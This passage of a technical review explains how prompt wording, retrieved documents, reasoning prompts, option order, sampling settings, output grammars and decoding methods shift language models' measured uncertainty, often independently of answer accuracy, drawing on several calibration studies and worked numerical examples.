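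The prompt made the averages more alike, with their spread relative to their mean falling from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.22 to 0.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a model can sound more thoughtful about its uncertainty while its wording is less informative about how consistent its answers are. This analysis doesn't compare the share of right answers under each prompt, so it can't show whether the prompt lowered uncertainty without improving the answers.

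The same limit applies to *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026), which also measured faithfulness. It compared six system prompts during training. Prompts that described confidence as an internal signal did better on this measure than one that described it as the chance of being correct.

### Answer letters, spaces and JSON

Multiple-choice tests often use the probabilities a model assigns to the letters A to D after the word "Answer:". The space before the letter can be a separate token or part of the letter's token. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two choices for 15 models on the same questions. Joining the space to the letter raised accuracy for all 15 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and lowered ECE for most. On another test, it raised accuracy by more than 11 percentage points for the largest model, Qwen 2.5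 72B.

*Mind the Gap* doesn't give average confidence, but its other numbers set limits on it:

|average confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE

This is because confidence that is too high in one bin can cancel confidence that is too low in another when we take the overall average, while ECE adds up the gaps regardless of direction. The limits for Llama 3.1 8B are:

| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE (percentage points) | Possible average confidence |
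|---|---|---|---|
| Separate space | 61.5% | 2.6 | 58.9–64.1% |
| Space joined to the letter | 63.9% | 0.5 | 63.4–64.4% |
| Separate space, options before the question | 44.5% | 6.8 | 37.7–51.3% |
| Joined space, five worked examples | 65.8% | 0.4 | 65.4–66.2% |

The first two ranges overlap, so we can't tell whether joining the space raised confidence. But moving the options before the question reduced accuracy by 17 points and must have reduced average confidence by at least 7.5 points. Of these last two formats, the one with lower uncertainty was also more accurate, so a developer choosing between them by average confidence would have picked the better one.

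In *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, Cook and Song (2026) compared plain-text and JSON output on five classification datasets and averaged the results over nine open models. When the models could output only valid labels, plain text gave an accuracy of 0.723, an AUROC of 0.763 and an ECE of 0.223, while JSON gave 0.715, 0.762 and 0.222. Without that restriction, accuracy was also nearly the same in both formats. They used only one prompt for each combination of method and dataset, so differences this small may not mean much.

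Replacing the full labels with single letters did more harm. In plain text, accuracy fell to 0.667 and ECE worsened to 0.256. AUROC, which measures how well confidence ranks the answers, stayed close at 0.758, so a developer who looked only at AUROC would have missed the loss of accuracy. Neither comparison includes average confidence, and the ECE values are too large for the inequality to show whether it rose or fell.

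The format in which a model reports its confidence can also affect measured calibration. Cook and Song asked each model for a percentage in one test and, in another, for one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident", which they converted to 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. When the confidence came after the answer, accuracy was almost the same with percentages (0.722) and phrases (0.723). The phrases made the scores look better calibrated (ECE improved from 0.212 to 0.150) but slightly worse at distinguishing errors from correct answers (AUROC fell from 0.658 to 0.636). Some of the improvement in ECE may come from the conversion, since "Very confident" counts as only 80%.

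Lengthening an answer can lower its perplexity if the added wording is predictable, but every extra token lowers its total probability. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) warns that its confidence score, a summed log-probability, is sensitive to label length. A comparison of short answers with full sentences therefore needs to score the same part of the answer in both cases and check whether that part is correct.

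The chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the model's reply, can also affect accuracy and calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), applying the template to instruction-tuned models raised average accuracy by 1.1% but also raised ECE by 2.74%. Confidence rising more than accuracy would explain this, but ECE alone can't show that it happened.

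### Option order

Reordering the answer options doesn't change the question or the correct answer, so it is a useful test of whether a model's confidence reflects its accuracy. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) measured accuracy and stated confidence across different orders. On questions where the model's most common answer changed with the order, accuracy was about 0.44, but the original model's average stated confidence was 0.85.

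Token probabilities are more informative: in two studies, high confidence was a fairly good sign that reordering the options would not change an answer. *Maya a1* (2026) tested a model that returns probabilities for the options without writing any text. Reordering changed its answer on 54% of the questions in the least confident third, but on only 8% in the most confident third. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) also found that order changed answers more often when the model was less certain.

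An answer can stay the same under reordering and still be wrong. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, some questions got the same wrong answer in every order. Accuracy on these questions was between 0.04 and 0.07, but every confidence measure tested averaged between 0.65 and 0.89.

Averaging the probabilities over several orders can improve answers while making the model look less certain. Suppose one order gives option A a probability of 0.9 and option B 0.1, while another gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. The two top probabilities, 0.9 and 0.8, average 0.85. Averaging each option's probabilities instead gives A 0.55 and B 0.45, so the top probability is 0.55. The top probability after averaging never exceeds the average of the separate top probabilities.

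*Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that averaging over four orders improved both accuracy and calibration in small models. Someone who chose the method with the highest confidence would have rejected this improvement. In *Maya a1*, though, a vote over about four orders raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 69.7%, because most errors were the same in every order.

### Worked examples

Worked examples can lower uncertainty and improve answers at the same time. In *Mind the Gap*, adding five examples to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the same questions. By the inequality above, its average confidence must have risen by between 1.0 and 2.7 points, roughly as much as its accuracy.

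*Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) found that accuracy generally improved with more examples in the prompt, but calibration error changed erratically and sometimes increased. So even if confidence is a good guide to the effect of using five examples, it may be a poor guide to the effect of using ten.

Adding examples to a prompt also doesn't reliably improve stated confidence. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) gave three models three examples each and measured the Brier score, a squared error for confidence where lower is better. The score improved slightly for all three models on school mathematics problems but got worse for all three on trivia questions, rising from 0.246 to 0.272 for Qwen3-8B. These scores measure the quality of the confidence estimates, so they don't show whether the examples changed the share of correct answers.

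The confidence scores in a prompt's examples can also affect a model's accuracy and stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues tried different example scores on three tasks with three models. A very high example score pushed the models toward reporting 8 to 10 for almost everything. Two identical scores also made the reports less varied, while two close but different scores tended to give higher accuracy and a better match between stated confidence and token probabilities. They used 5 and 6 in one of their prompts, so their baseline for stated confidence depended partly on the example scores they chose.

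## Experiments on added documents and reasoning steps

Developers often add documents from a search to the prompt, or ask the model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Both can make answers more correct, so some of the fall in uncertainty that follows may be justified.

### Relevant information

Zhang, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, give a theoretical reason to expect a justified fall. They model text generation as three steps:

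response = g_y( g_c( g_x(prompt) ) )

The function g_x maps the prompt to a concept, roughly what the prompt is about. Then g_c maps that concept to a response concept, or what the answer should convey, and g_y turns the response concept into words. A vague prompt fits many concepts. "Tell me about the mathematician" could refer to thousands of people, but adding "English", "cryptanalyst" and "introduced a model of general-purpose computers" leaves only Alan Turing.

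Zhang, Verma and colleagues prove that each relevant detail reduces the entropy over response concepts, on the assumption that the model has learned these mappings. With a fully informative prompt, the remaining entropy is:

H(response | response concept) + ε

The first term comes from the many ways to phrase the same response, and the second, ε, comes from any randomness left in g_c. Neither depends on whether the response is right, and Zhang, Verma and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty g_c can produce a bad answer with low uncertainty.

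Extra information lowers entropy on average, but a single relevant document can raise it for good reason. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 0.9 and Canberra 0.1, and a document about the country's parliament moves both to 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69 nats, although the model is now more likely to answer correctly.

To test how uncertainty relates to accuracy, they blanked out a growing share of the tokens in multiple-choice questions on medicine and science, and sampled 100 answers per question from each of six models. As the blanks increased, accuracy fell and entropy rose for every model. Restoring the tokens would reverse both changes, so this is good evidence that relevant information can lower uncertainty and improve answers together.

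In a separate test, inserting unrelated sentences into a prompt raised uncertainty. If that always happened, developers could at least trust that unrelated text would not make a model look more certain.

### Irrelevant documents

Prompts do not always lower a model's measured uncertainty without making its answers more correct. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds what it finds to the prompt. Soudani and colleagues imitated a very bad search by adding a random document. They tested two small open models, Llama-2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, which are now several generations old.

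The largest effect was for Mistral on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many little-known people and things. Adding an irrelevant document lowered predictive entropy from 1.51 to 0.94 without improving accuracy. Another metric, roughly a count of the different meanings among ten sampled answers, fell from 4.18 to 1.08. It was also 1.08 with a document chosen for its relevance, so this metric could not be used to tell a useless document from a useful one.

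Soudani and colleagues' results are more mixed than their conclusion that adding any context lowers uncertainty. The table shows average predictive entropy without a document and with an irrelevant one. The last column includes only questions for which the model's main answer stayed the same.

| Model and questions | All questions | Same answer both times |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, PopQA | 1.29 → 1.11 | 0.90 → 0.91 |
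| Llama 2, TriviaQA | 1.14 → 1.42 | 0.87 → 1.16 |
| Llama 2, NQ-open | 1.98 → 1.92 | 2.07 → 2.25 |
| Mistral, PopQA | 1.51 → 0.94 | 1.01 → 1.09 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.96 → 1.08 | 0.66 → 0.78 |
| Mistral, NQ-open | 1.98 → 1.28 | 2.23 → 1.78 |

When the answer stayed the same, entropy usually rose, though often only slightly. Mistral's large drop in entropy on PopQA must come from questions where its answer changed. On those questions, the answers it gave with the document varied less between samples than the ones it gave without it, but no more of them were correct.

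The model may have copied a name from the document, or it may have kept replying that the document did not contain the answer. In the second case, the lower entropy would be fairly harmless, because exact match counts each of those replies as an error.

The last row is stronger evidence that a prompt can lower measured uncertainty without making answers more correct. On NQ-open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, adding an irrelevant document lowered Mistral's entropy from 2.23 to 1.78 but did not change its answers, so its accuracy stayed the same.

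The document may not be the only cause, though. Only the prompt with a document included an instruction to answer in at most ten tokens, and Kim and Kang found that an instruction to give only a short guess can greatly change token probabilities. A cleaner test would put the length limit in both prompts. The limit does not always lower entropy, since entropy rose with the TriviaQA prompts, which also included it.

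### Five axioms for added documents

Soudani and colleagues propose five axioms, or conditions that a good uncertainty metric should meet when a document is added to the prompt. They assume the document is true and does not contradict itself. For example, if a model correctly names Old Trafford as Manchester United's stadium, a document that confirms this should lower the model's uncertainty. If the model answers "Wembley" and still gives that answer with the document in the prompt, its uncertainty should rise.

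The last column of the table shows how Llama 2's semantic entropy changed on PopQA. The first four rows use documents from a standard search system, and the fifth uses random documents.

| Axiom | Model's answer | Document | Uncertainty should | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays right | Supports it | Fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| 2 | Stays wrong | Contradicts it | Rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
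| 3 | Changes from wrong to right | Supports the new answer | Fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| 4 | Changes from right to wrong | Contradicts the new answer | Rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| 5 | Stays the same | Is unrelated | Stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

Their main test for the first four axioms compares answers with a reference answer and does not check what each document contains. The second row therefore includes every question on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, even if the search found nothing useful.

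Semantic entropy fell in all four rows that use search results, so it met the two axioms that require a fall and failed the two that require a rise. The other metrics mostly followed the same pattern, and none fully met axioms 2, 4 and 5. One of the exceptions on TriviaQA was Llama 2's predictive entropy, which rose from 0.89 to 1.36 when the model changed from a right answer to a wrong one, as axiom 4 requires.

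These metrics can't separately check an answer against the document, so they will be low if the model confidently misreads the document.

### Adjusting the score

Soudani and colleagues' remedy is to add such a check. They multiply the uncertainty score by a factor that depends on whether the two answers agree and whether the document supports them:

factor = k₄ − (k₁ × agreement + k₂ × support for old answer + k₃ × support for new answer)

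Other models score agreement and support between 0 and 1. The best version used MiniCheck, a model that checks whether a text supports a statement, with k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. With these values, the factor depends almost entirely on whether the document supports the final answer. When the answer stays the same, the factor is 0.20 if the document fully supports it, which lowers the uncertainty score by 80%, and 1.15 if the document gives it no support.

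The adjustment made semantic entropy better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, especially for Llama 2:

| Questions | AUROC for Llama 2 | AUROC for Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-open | 0.675 → 0.759 | 0.657 → 0.697 |
| TriviaQA | 0.734 → 0.798 | 0.788 → 0.777 |
| PopQA | 0.638 → 0.725 | 0.685 → 0.701 |

Soudani and colleagues take this as evidence that meeting the axioms improves a metric. But they chose the four coefficients by searching for values that both met the axioms and gave a high AUROC on 300 labelled questions from each set, so it is unsurprising that both improved.

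AUROC can also improve when axiom 2 is met no more often than before. For Llama 2 on PopQA, semantic entropy met that axiom in 31.5% of cases both before and after the adjustment. The adjustment multiplies uncertainty by at most 1.20, which would raise the average for unchanged wrong answers from 3.38 to 4.06, still below the 4.10 without a document. Most of the AUROC gain probably comes from lowering the uncertainty of answers that the document supports.

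The adjustment is also reliable only if the document is true. If a false document fully supports a false answer, the factor is at most 0.30, so the wrong answer looks much more certain than before.

### Mixing useful and useless documents

Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *URAG* that irrelevant documents can lower both certainty and accuracy. They tested several RAG methods, most of them with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Whenever a method retrieved ten documents, they added ten irrelevant ones.

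Most methods became less accurate and less certain when choosing the right description for a code change (LCA) and when checking claims made in a conversation (DialFact). Accuracy and certainty changed little on a Python programming task (ODEX), probably because the model could already answer 88% of the questions without documents.

This is consistent with the Mistral result. Soudani and colleagues compared an irrelevant document with no document at all, while Nguyen and colleagues mixed irrelevant documents with useful ones, so the irrelevant documents could keep the model from using the useful ones.

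They also measured uncertainty differently, by counting how many answer options the model could not rule out. To do this, they took questions with known answers and found a cutoff that the correct option's probability exceeded about 90% of the time. On a new question, they counted the options above the cutoff. (They averaged this count with one from a related method.)

This count can rise while entropy falls. Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10, and the cutoff is 0.2, so one option passes. A new prompt then makes the model overconfident, and the probabilities become 0.95, 0.03, 0.015 and 0.005. Because the model now often gives the correct option very little probability, the cutoff has to drop to 0.02, and two options pass. Entropy falls from 1.11 to 0.24 while the count rises from one to two.

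The count therefore uses correctness labels, unlike the six metrics defined at the start. This makes it more trustworthy, but it also builds in some link between the count and accuracy. Across RAG methods, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.76 between average accuracy and the average count. Part of this correlation probably comes from one method that used a different, weaker model and had both the lowest accuracy and the highest count.

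Useful documents often improved both accuracy and uncertainty. On DialFact, a simple search raised accuracy from 0.47 to 0.72 and reduced the count from 2.55 to 2.05 options. On a set of health questions, however, the same method raised accuracy from 0.45 to 0.54 while the count barely changed, from 2.62 to 2.65, so a developer who looked only at uncertainty would have missed the improvement.

The two measures can also point to different choices. HyDE, another RAG method, has the model write an imaginary document that answers the question, then searches for real documents like it. On the code task, the results depended on how many documents it retrieved:

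| Documents retrieved | Accuracy | Options not ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 2.38 |
| 50 | 0.82 | 2.24 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 2.18 |
| 500 | 0.73 | 2.16 |

With HyDE, which searches using a hypothetical answer written by the model, going from 10 documents to 500 lowered uncertainty without changing accuracy. Uncertainty was lowest with 500 documents, so choosing the setting by uncertainty would lose nine percentage points of accuracy compared with using 50. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that HyDE finds documents that support the model's own guess. With a method that searches using several rewordings of the question, the same increase in documents raised uncertainty and lowered accuracy.

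Uncertainty can also rise without a change in accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues showed the model its own confidence scores from an earlier attempt and asked the question again. With RAPTOR, a method that searches summaries as well as original text, the count on the code task rose from 2.70 to 3.84, while accuracy stayed at 0.73.

### Reasoning before the answer

Chain-of-thought prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested the instruction "Think about it step by step" on multiple-choice questions. The table shows results for two small open models without and with the instruction.

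| Model and test | Accuracy | Entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ARC-Challenge | 67.4% → 87.9% | 67.7 → 4.9 | 0.782 → 0.702 |
| Same model, CommonsenseQA | 59.3% → 72.4% | 82.6 → 5.5 | 0.731 → 0.683 |
| Same model, MMLU | 54.6% → 77.4% | 80.7 → 10.6 | 0.718 → 0.642 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% → 97.7% | 24.0 → 6.6 | 0.860 → 0.774 |
| Same model, CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 26.3 → 13.5 | 0.798 → 0.747 |
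| Same model, MMLU | 80.8% → 91.6% | 46.9 → 21.4 | 0.800 → 0.761 |

Accuracy rose in every row, so the prompts that lowered uncertainty here also gave better answers. The gain for the DeepSeek model is probably larger than usual, because it was trained to reason and does unusually badly when it cannot.

But entropy became a worse predictor of which answers were right. With reasoning, the DeepSeek model had lower entropy than the Llama model on all three tests but got more questions wrong on each.

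AUROC fell in every row too. Two other reasoning prompts that Cheng and colleagues tried also lowered it for both models on all three tests. Reasoning may cause part of the fall by correcting the mistakes that were easiest to spot. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to tell from right answers, even if the model's confidence in them had not changed.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the probabilities of wrong answers also changed. The DeepSeek model's wrong answers on ARC-Challenge tended to have lower probabilities than its answers as a whole when it did not reason first, but similarly high probabilities when it did.

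This happens because the text before the answer includes the model's own reasoning. If the reasoning ends with "so the answer must be B", the letter B is easy to predict, whether or not the reasoning was sound. The probability of the final answer then mostly measures whether the answer matches the reasoning.

Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of attempts and to C in 40%, and that each time the model gives its own conclusion a probability of 0.99. Averaging over possible lines of reasoning gives:

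P(B) = 0.60 × 0.99 + 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.598

The model answers B about 60% of the time and C about 40%, but every response shows a confidence of 0.99. If B is right, about 40% of responses are wrong with the same confidence as the correct ones.

Sampling several responses would reveal the split, so metrics based on agreement between samples should remain more reliable under reasoning prompts. They would still miss cases where every line of reasoning leads to the same wrong answer, like the unanimous errors Tan and colleagues studied.

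### How detectors coped with reasoning

Cheng and colleagues then tested eight hallucination detectors, which score how likely an answer is to be false, on three question sets and a set of news articles to summarise. Reasoning prompts lowered AUROC in 440 of 768 combinations of detector, model, task, prompt and labelling method.

Each detector appeared in 96 combinations. With reasoning, perplexity got worse in 64 of them, and a method that asks the model to check its own answer got worse in 68. EigenScore, which compares the model's internal representations of several sampled answers, got worse in 48, and a method that looks for contradictions between samples got worse in 56. If reasoning had no overall effect, we would expect about 48 declines, so comparing samples seems to help modestly. A detector based on the model's internal attention had the fewest declines, 41, and needs only one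 response.

One example shows how sampling can help. A model wrongly answered a question about Walter Matthau's first film and added that its answer was based on reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. When Cheng and colleagues drew 15 more answers for EigenScore, three of them named the right film, *The Kentuckian*.

The results also depended heavily on how Cheng and colleagues judged correctness. Perplexity got worse in 41 of 48 combinations when they labelled answers by matching their text to a reference, but in only 23 when they labelled them by meaning. The evidence of harm is therefore stronger for multiple-choice questions, where the right option is clear, than for free-form answers.

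### Confidence scores that track length

Some methods measure confidence throughout the reasoning instead of only at the answer. One of them, DeepConf, starts with a confidence score for each token, computed from the k most likely candidates at that position:

token confidence = −(log p₁ + … + log p_k) / k

This formula looks backwards, because it gives high values when the model is sure. If one candidate has nearly all the probability, the others have tiny probabilities and therefore very negative logarithms. With three candidates, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give a score of 3.08, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 give 1.11.

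DeepConf averages these scores over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and takes the lowest average as the score for the whole response. Developers can use it to discard low-scoring responses before taking a majority vote, or to stop a response early.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, found that this score mostly measured how long the reasoning was. He or she sampled 16 responses to each of 500 mathematics problems from a small DeepSeek model and checked how well different scores separated right from wrong responses to the same problem:

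| Score | AUROC, competition problems | AUROC, school problems |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf's lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length alone, shortest ranked best | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf's score with the effect of length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

After removing the effect of length, the confidence score was no better than chance. A longer response has more windows, so the lowest average confidence among them tends to be lower by chance. Averaging over the tokens in each window would normally remove most of this effect, but token confidence drifts slowly, so whole windows can be high or low.

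Mallappa checked this within single responses to the competition problems. As the scored part grew from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, the lowest average fell by 0.74. With the tokens shuffled to remove the slow drift, it fell by only 0.15.

A prompt that only makes a model reason more briefly could therefore improve this score. Shorter responses to the same problem were more often right, so brevity might sometimes accompany better answers, but that does not mean that forcing a model to be brief makes it more accurate. Cutting off every response at a fixed length reduced the accuracy of the majority vote.

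Mallappa's model has only 1.5 billion parameters, and just 31 of the competition problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. DeepConf's developers reported gains with much larger models on harder problems, where length may matter less.

### Newer reasoning models

Tests on models from 2025 suggest that the effect of reasoning on confidence depends on the model. In *When Thinking Hurts*, Singal (2026) gave four models that can read images the same 1,000 questions about whether an object appears in a photograph. The table shows how well entropy separated wrong "yes" answers from right ones.

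| Model | Writes reasoning | AUROC, entropy of the answer | AUROC, entropy of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | Never | 0.899 | – |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Always | 0.492 | 0.647 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | Almost always | 0.716 | 0.759 |
| InternVL3-8B | Half the time | 0.675 | 0.608 |

For InternVL3, the entropy of the reasoning covers only the questions on which the model reasoned. The entropy of its answers to those questions had an AUROC of 0.602.

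The two Qwen models show a more extreme form of the problem that Cheng and colleagues found. When these models reasoned, the entropy of their final answers predicted correctness no better than chance. But GLM also reasoned, and the entropy of its answers remained informative, so reasoning does not always make this measure useless.

The Qwen comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two versions had different training. Singal attributes the differences between model families to how their developers trained them. Each model also gave only 34 to 51 wrong "yes" answers.

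These models are newer than those in the other experiments but still small, with eight or nine billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models. The models always output the most likely next token. Singal suggests that sampling tokens at random instead might make the answer's entropy informative again for models like Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

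## Sampling settings and how log-probabilities are reported

Singal's models always output the most likely token, but most software also offers other sampling settings, which control how each token is chosen from the model's probabilities. These settings can change an uncertainty metric even when the model, prompt and answer stay the same. A developer who compares two prompts under different settings may therefore attribute a change to the prompt when the settings caused it.

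### From logits to a token

An inference engine is the program that runs a model and returns its text. vLLM, an open-source engine, produces each token in roughly this order:

1. The network computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary.
2. The engine rules out forbidden tokens and adds any bonus or handicap that the developer has set for particular tokens.
3. Penalties lower the logits of tokens that have already appeared, to discourage repetition.
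4. Temperature divides all the logits by the same number.
5. Truncation discards unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely ones, and top-p keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
6. The engine rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and draws a token.

An engine can record a log-probability after step 1 (the raw value) or after step 5 (the processed value). Forbidding tokens and penalising repetition can change which token is most likely. Temperature and truncation change the most likely token's processed probability, but not which token it is.

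Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and chooses among four cities, each a single token. The developer sets the temperature to 0.5 and top-p to 0.9, and the engine samples "Sydney".

| | Sydney | Canberra (correct) | Melbourne | Perth | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 1.14 |
| After temperature | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 | 0.81 |
| After top-p (processed) | 0.735 | 0.265 | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |

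The same wrong answer has a raw log-probability of −0.69 and a processed one of −0.31, which correspond to perplexities of 2.00 and 1.36. With top-k set to 1, every generated token would have a processed probability of 1, so any generated text would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value.

vLLM treats temperature 0 as a special case. When every request in a batch uses it, the engine picks the most likely token and skips the temperature and truncation steps, so the processed probability of "Sydney" is 0.50. At a temperature of 0.01, the model would also practically always answer "Sydney", but the processed probability would be almost exactly 1.

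### What the engines report by default

Engines don't agree on which value to report:

| Engine | Default | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM V1 | Raw | Processed |
| vLLM V0, the older version | After penalties and temperature | – |
| SGLang | After temperature | Raw |
| TensorRT-LLM | Raw | Processed |

The guide to vLLM V1 warns that the log-probabilities returned by default do not reflect the probabilities the engine used for sampling. The entry for SGLang, another open-source engine, is based on SGLang's *Environment Variables*, which lists a switch for returning the original values that is off by default. Moving the Sydney example from vLLM V1 to SGLang would raise the reported probability from 0.50 to at least 0.685.

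The default for log-probabilities in TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's engine, appears in *SamplingParams*, a reference page hosted outside NVIDIA's site. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* page recommends log-probabilities for "uncertainty estimation" but doesn't mention whether the engine computes them before or after temperature. A developer who follows that advice could easily end up comparing raw scores from one system with processed scores from another.

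Upgrading an engine can change the reported log-probabilities, just as switching engines can. Between V0 and V1, vLLM's default changed from processed to raw log-probabilities, so at a temperature below 1 the reported confidence in a given answer would usually drop. In a post on vLLM's forum, *Degraded RL training with v0.10.2*, a user who had previously patched the engine to export log-probabilities after temperature scaling reported that training rewards got worse after an upgrade. The user only suspected that changes to the sampler were responsible, which shows how hard such a change can be to trace.

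Raw log-probabilities are better for comparing prompts because the sampling settings do not rescale them. The settings still affect them indirectly by changing which tokens the engine draws. In the Sydney example without top-p, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the average raw log-probability of the sampled answer from −1.14 to −0.91, because the engine draws "Sydney" more often. Comparing two prompts therefore requires using the same settings and the same kind of log-probability for both.

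### Grammars that forbid tokens

Developers who need valid JSON, or one of a few fixed labels, can have the engine enforce a grammar, a set of rules for which tokens may come next. This is stricter than asking for JSON in the prompt, because the model can't output a token that the rules forbid.

vLLM enforces a list of allowed tokens by setting the logits of all the others to minus infinity, and a grammar can work the same way. The exponential of minus infinity is 0, so the forbidden tokens drop out of the softmax sum and the rest share the whole probability:

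new p(t) = p(t) / (sum of p over the allowed tokens)

Suppose a user sends a photo of a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The model gives a probability of 0.90 to "I", the start of "I can't tell from a photo", 0.08 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "No". A grammar that allows only "Yes" or "No" raises the probability of "Yes" to 0.08 / 0.10, or 0.80. The log-probability of "Yes" is −2.53 before the grammar is applied (raw) and −0.22 after (processed). The model has no new information about the mushroom, but a confidence filter that uses processed values might accept the answer.

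The raw value can be misleading too. If the 0.90 had gone to "The", as the start of "The mushroom is safe", the model would have been fairly sure of its answer but unlikely to phrase it as "Yes", so the 0.08 would greatly understate its confidence. Logging the total probability of the allowed tokens, 0.10 here, would at least show that the grammar had excluded the model's most likely wording, though not why that wording was most likely.

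A grammar can also leave only one legal token, such as a quotation mark or a bracket. That token gets a processed probability of 1, whatever the model would have written. Such tokens lower the processed perplexity of a JSON answer, as predictable boilerplate does, but here the engine guarantees the effect.

### Decoding methods that rewrite the probabilities

Some decoding methods do more than rescale the model's probabilities. In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) compared nine decoding methods on trivia questions, news summaries, German-to-English translation and programming problems. They kept the prompts fixed, so differences in uncertainty came from the decoding method. Most of their models had seven or eight billion parameters.

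The two uncertainty metrics were negative log-likelihood and mean token entropy. Negative log-likelihood is the log-probability of the whole answer with its sign reversed. Mean token entropy is the token entropy averaged over the answer.

To judge how useful each metric was, they calculated a prediction-rejection ratio. Imagine discarding answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and recording the average quality of those that remain. Plotting this average against the number of discarded answers gives a curve. The ratio compares the area under it with the area for an ideal ranking, which discards the worst answers first:

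prediction-rejection ratio = area when ranked by uncertainty / area when ranked by true quality

Suppose two of four answers are right. The ideal ranking discards both wrong answers first, so the share of right answers among those left goes from 0.50 to 0.67, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.79. If the ranking from the uncertainty metric discards a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, the shares are 0.50, 0.67, 0.50 and 1, with an average of 0.67. The ratio of the metric's average to the ideal average is 0.84.

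This formula can't give a negative number when quality runs from 0 to 1, but Hashimoto and colleagues report several negative ratios. Their software probably first subtracts from both areas the result of discarding answers at random, which is 0.50 in the example. The example's ratio would then be 0.57, and a ratio of 0 would mean no better than discarding at random. Hashimoto and colleagues multiply all their ratios by 100.

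DoLa, one of the nine methods, is designed to make answers more factual. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and one can compute next-token logits from an earlier layer as well as from the last. DoLa picks an earlier layer whose predictions differ strongly from the final ones and adjusts the probabilities using the difference between the two sets of logits, which favours tokens whose scores grew in the later layers.

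The table compares greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, with DoLa on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023. The ratios are for mean token entropy.

| Task and quality measure | Quality | Mean token entropy | Prediction-rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA), word overlap with the reference | 11.36 → 11.60 | 0.13 → 0.05 | 49.13 → 49.23 |
| Translation, Comet score | 66.62 → 66.00 | 0.25 → 0.18 | 25.03 → 17.36 |
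| Programming, share of problems solved | 34.76 → 36.59 | 0.10 → 0.05 | −13.49 → −17.41 |
| Summaries, word overlap with the reference | 15.08 → 17.86 | 0.16 → 0.19 | 8.07 → 5.51 |

On the trivia questions, entropy fell by more than half, but answer quality and the usefulness of the ranking barely changed. The ratio rose by 0.10, far less than its standard deviation of about 0.9. DoLa also cut entropy by 40% to 50% on these questions in two other models, and the ratio fell by about two points in each.

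The quality measure for trivia is a weak proxy for correctness because it counts overlapping words, so a chat model that puts the right name in a full sentence gets a low score. The translation result is less affected by this problem, and it is less favorable to DoLa. Entropy fell by more than a quarter, but the translations were slightly worse and entropy predicted their quality less well.

The summaries, by contrast, had higher entropy and better quality. A developer who chose the method with lower entropy would have picked the worse one for both translation and summaries.

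Contrastive search, which penalises tokens that resemble the preceding text, had a higher average ratio than greedy decoding in all three main models. The higher ratio did not come from lower entropy. With Llama-2-7B-Chat, entropy was 0.13 for both methods on trivia answers, and 0.40 for contrastive search against 0.16 for greedy decoding on summaries. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that contrastive search does well because it reduces repetition, a known cause of overconfidence, without altering the model's original probabilities.

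### Scores that are no longer probabilities

SLED, another method meant to improve factuality, adjusts the final logits using information from earlier layers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat on TriviaQA, SLED's average negative log-likelihood was −1,720.95, compared with 8.43 for greedy decoding.

A valid probability cannot produce a negative value here, because a log-probability is never above 0. For the value to be −1,720.95, the answer's probability would have to be exp(1,720.95), a number with 748 digits. The software probably added up the adjusted scores without first converting them back into probabilities that sum to 1.

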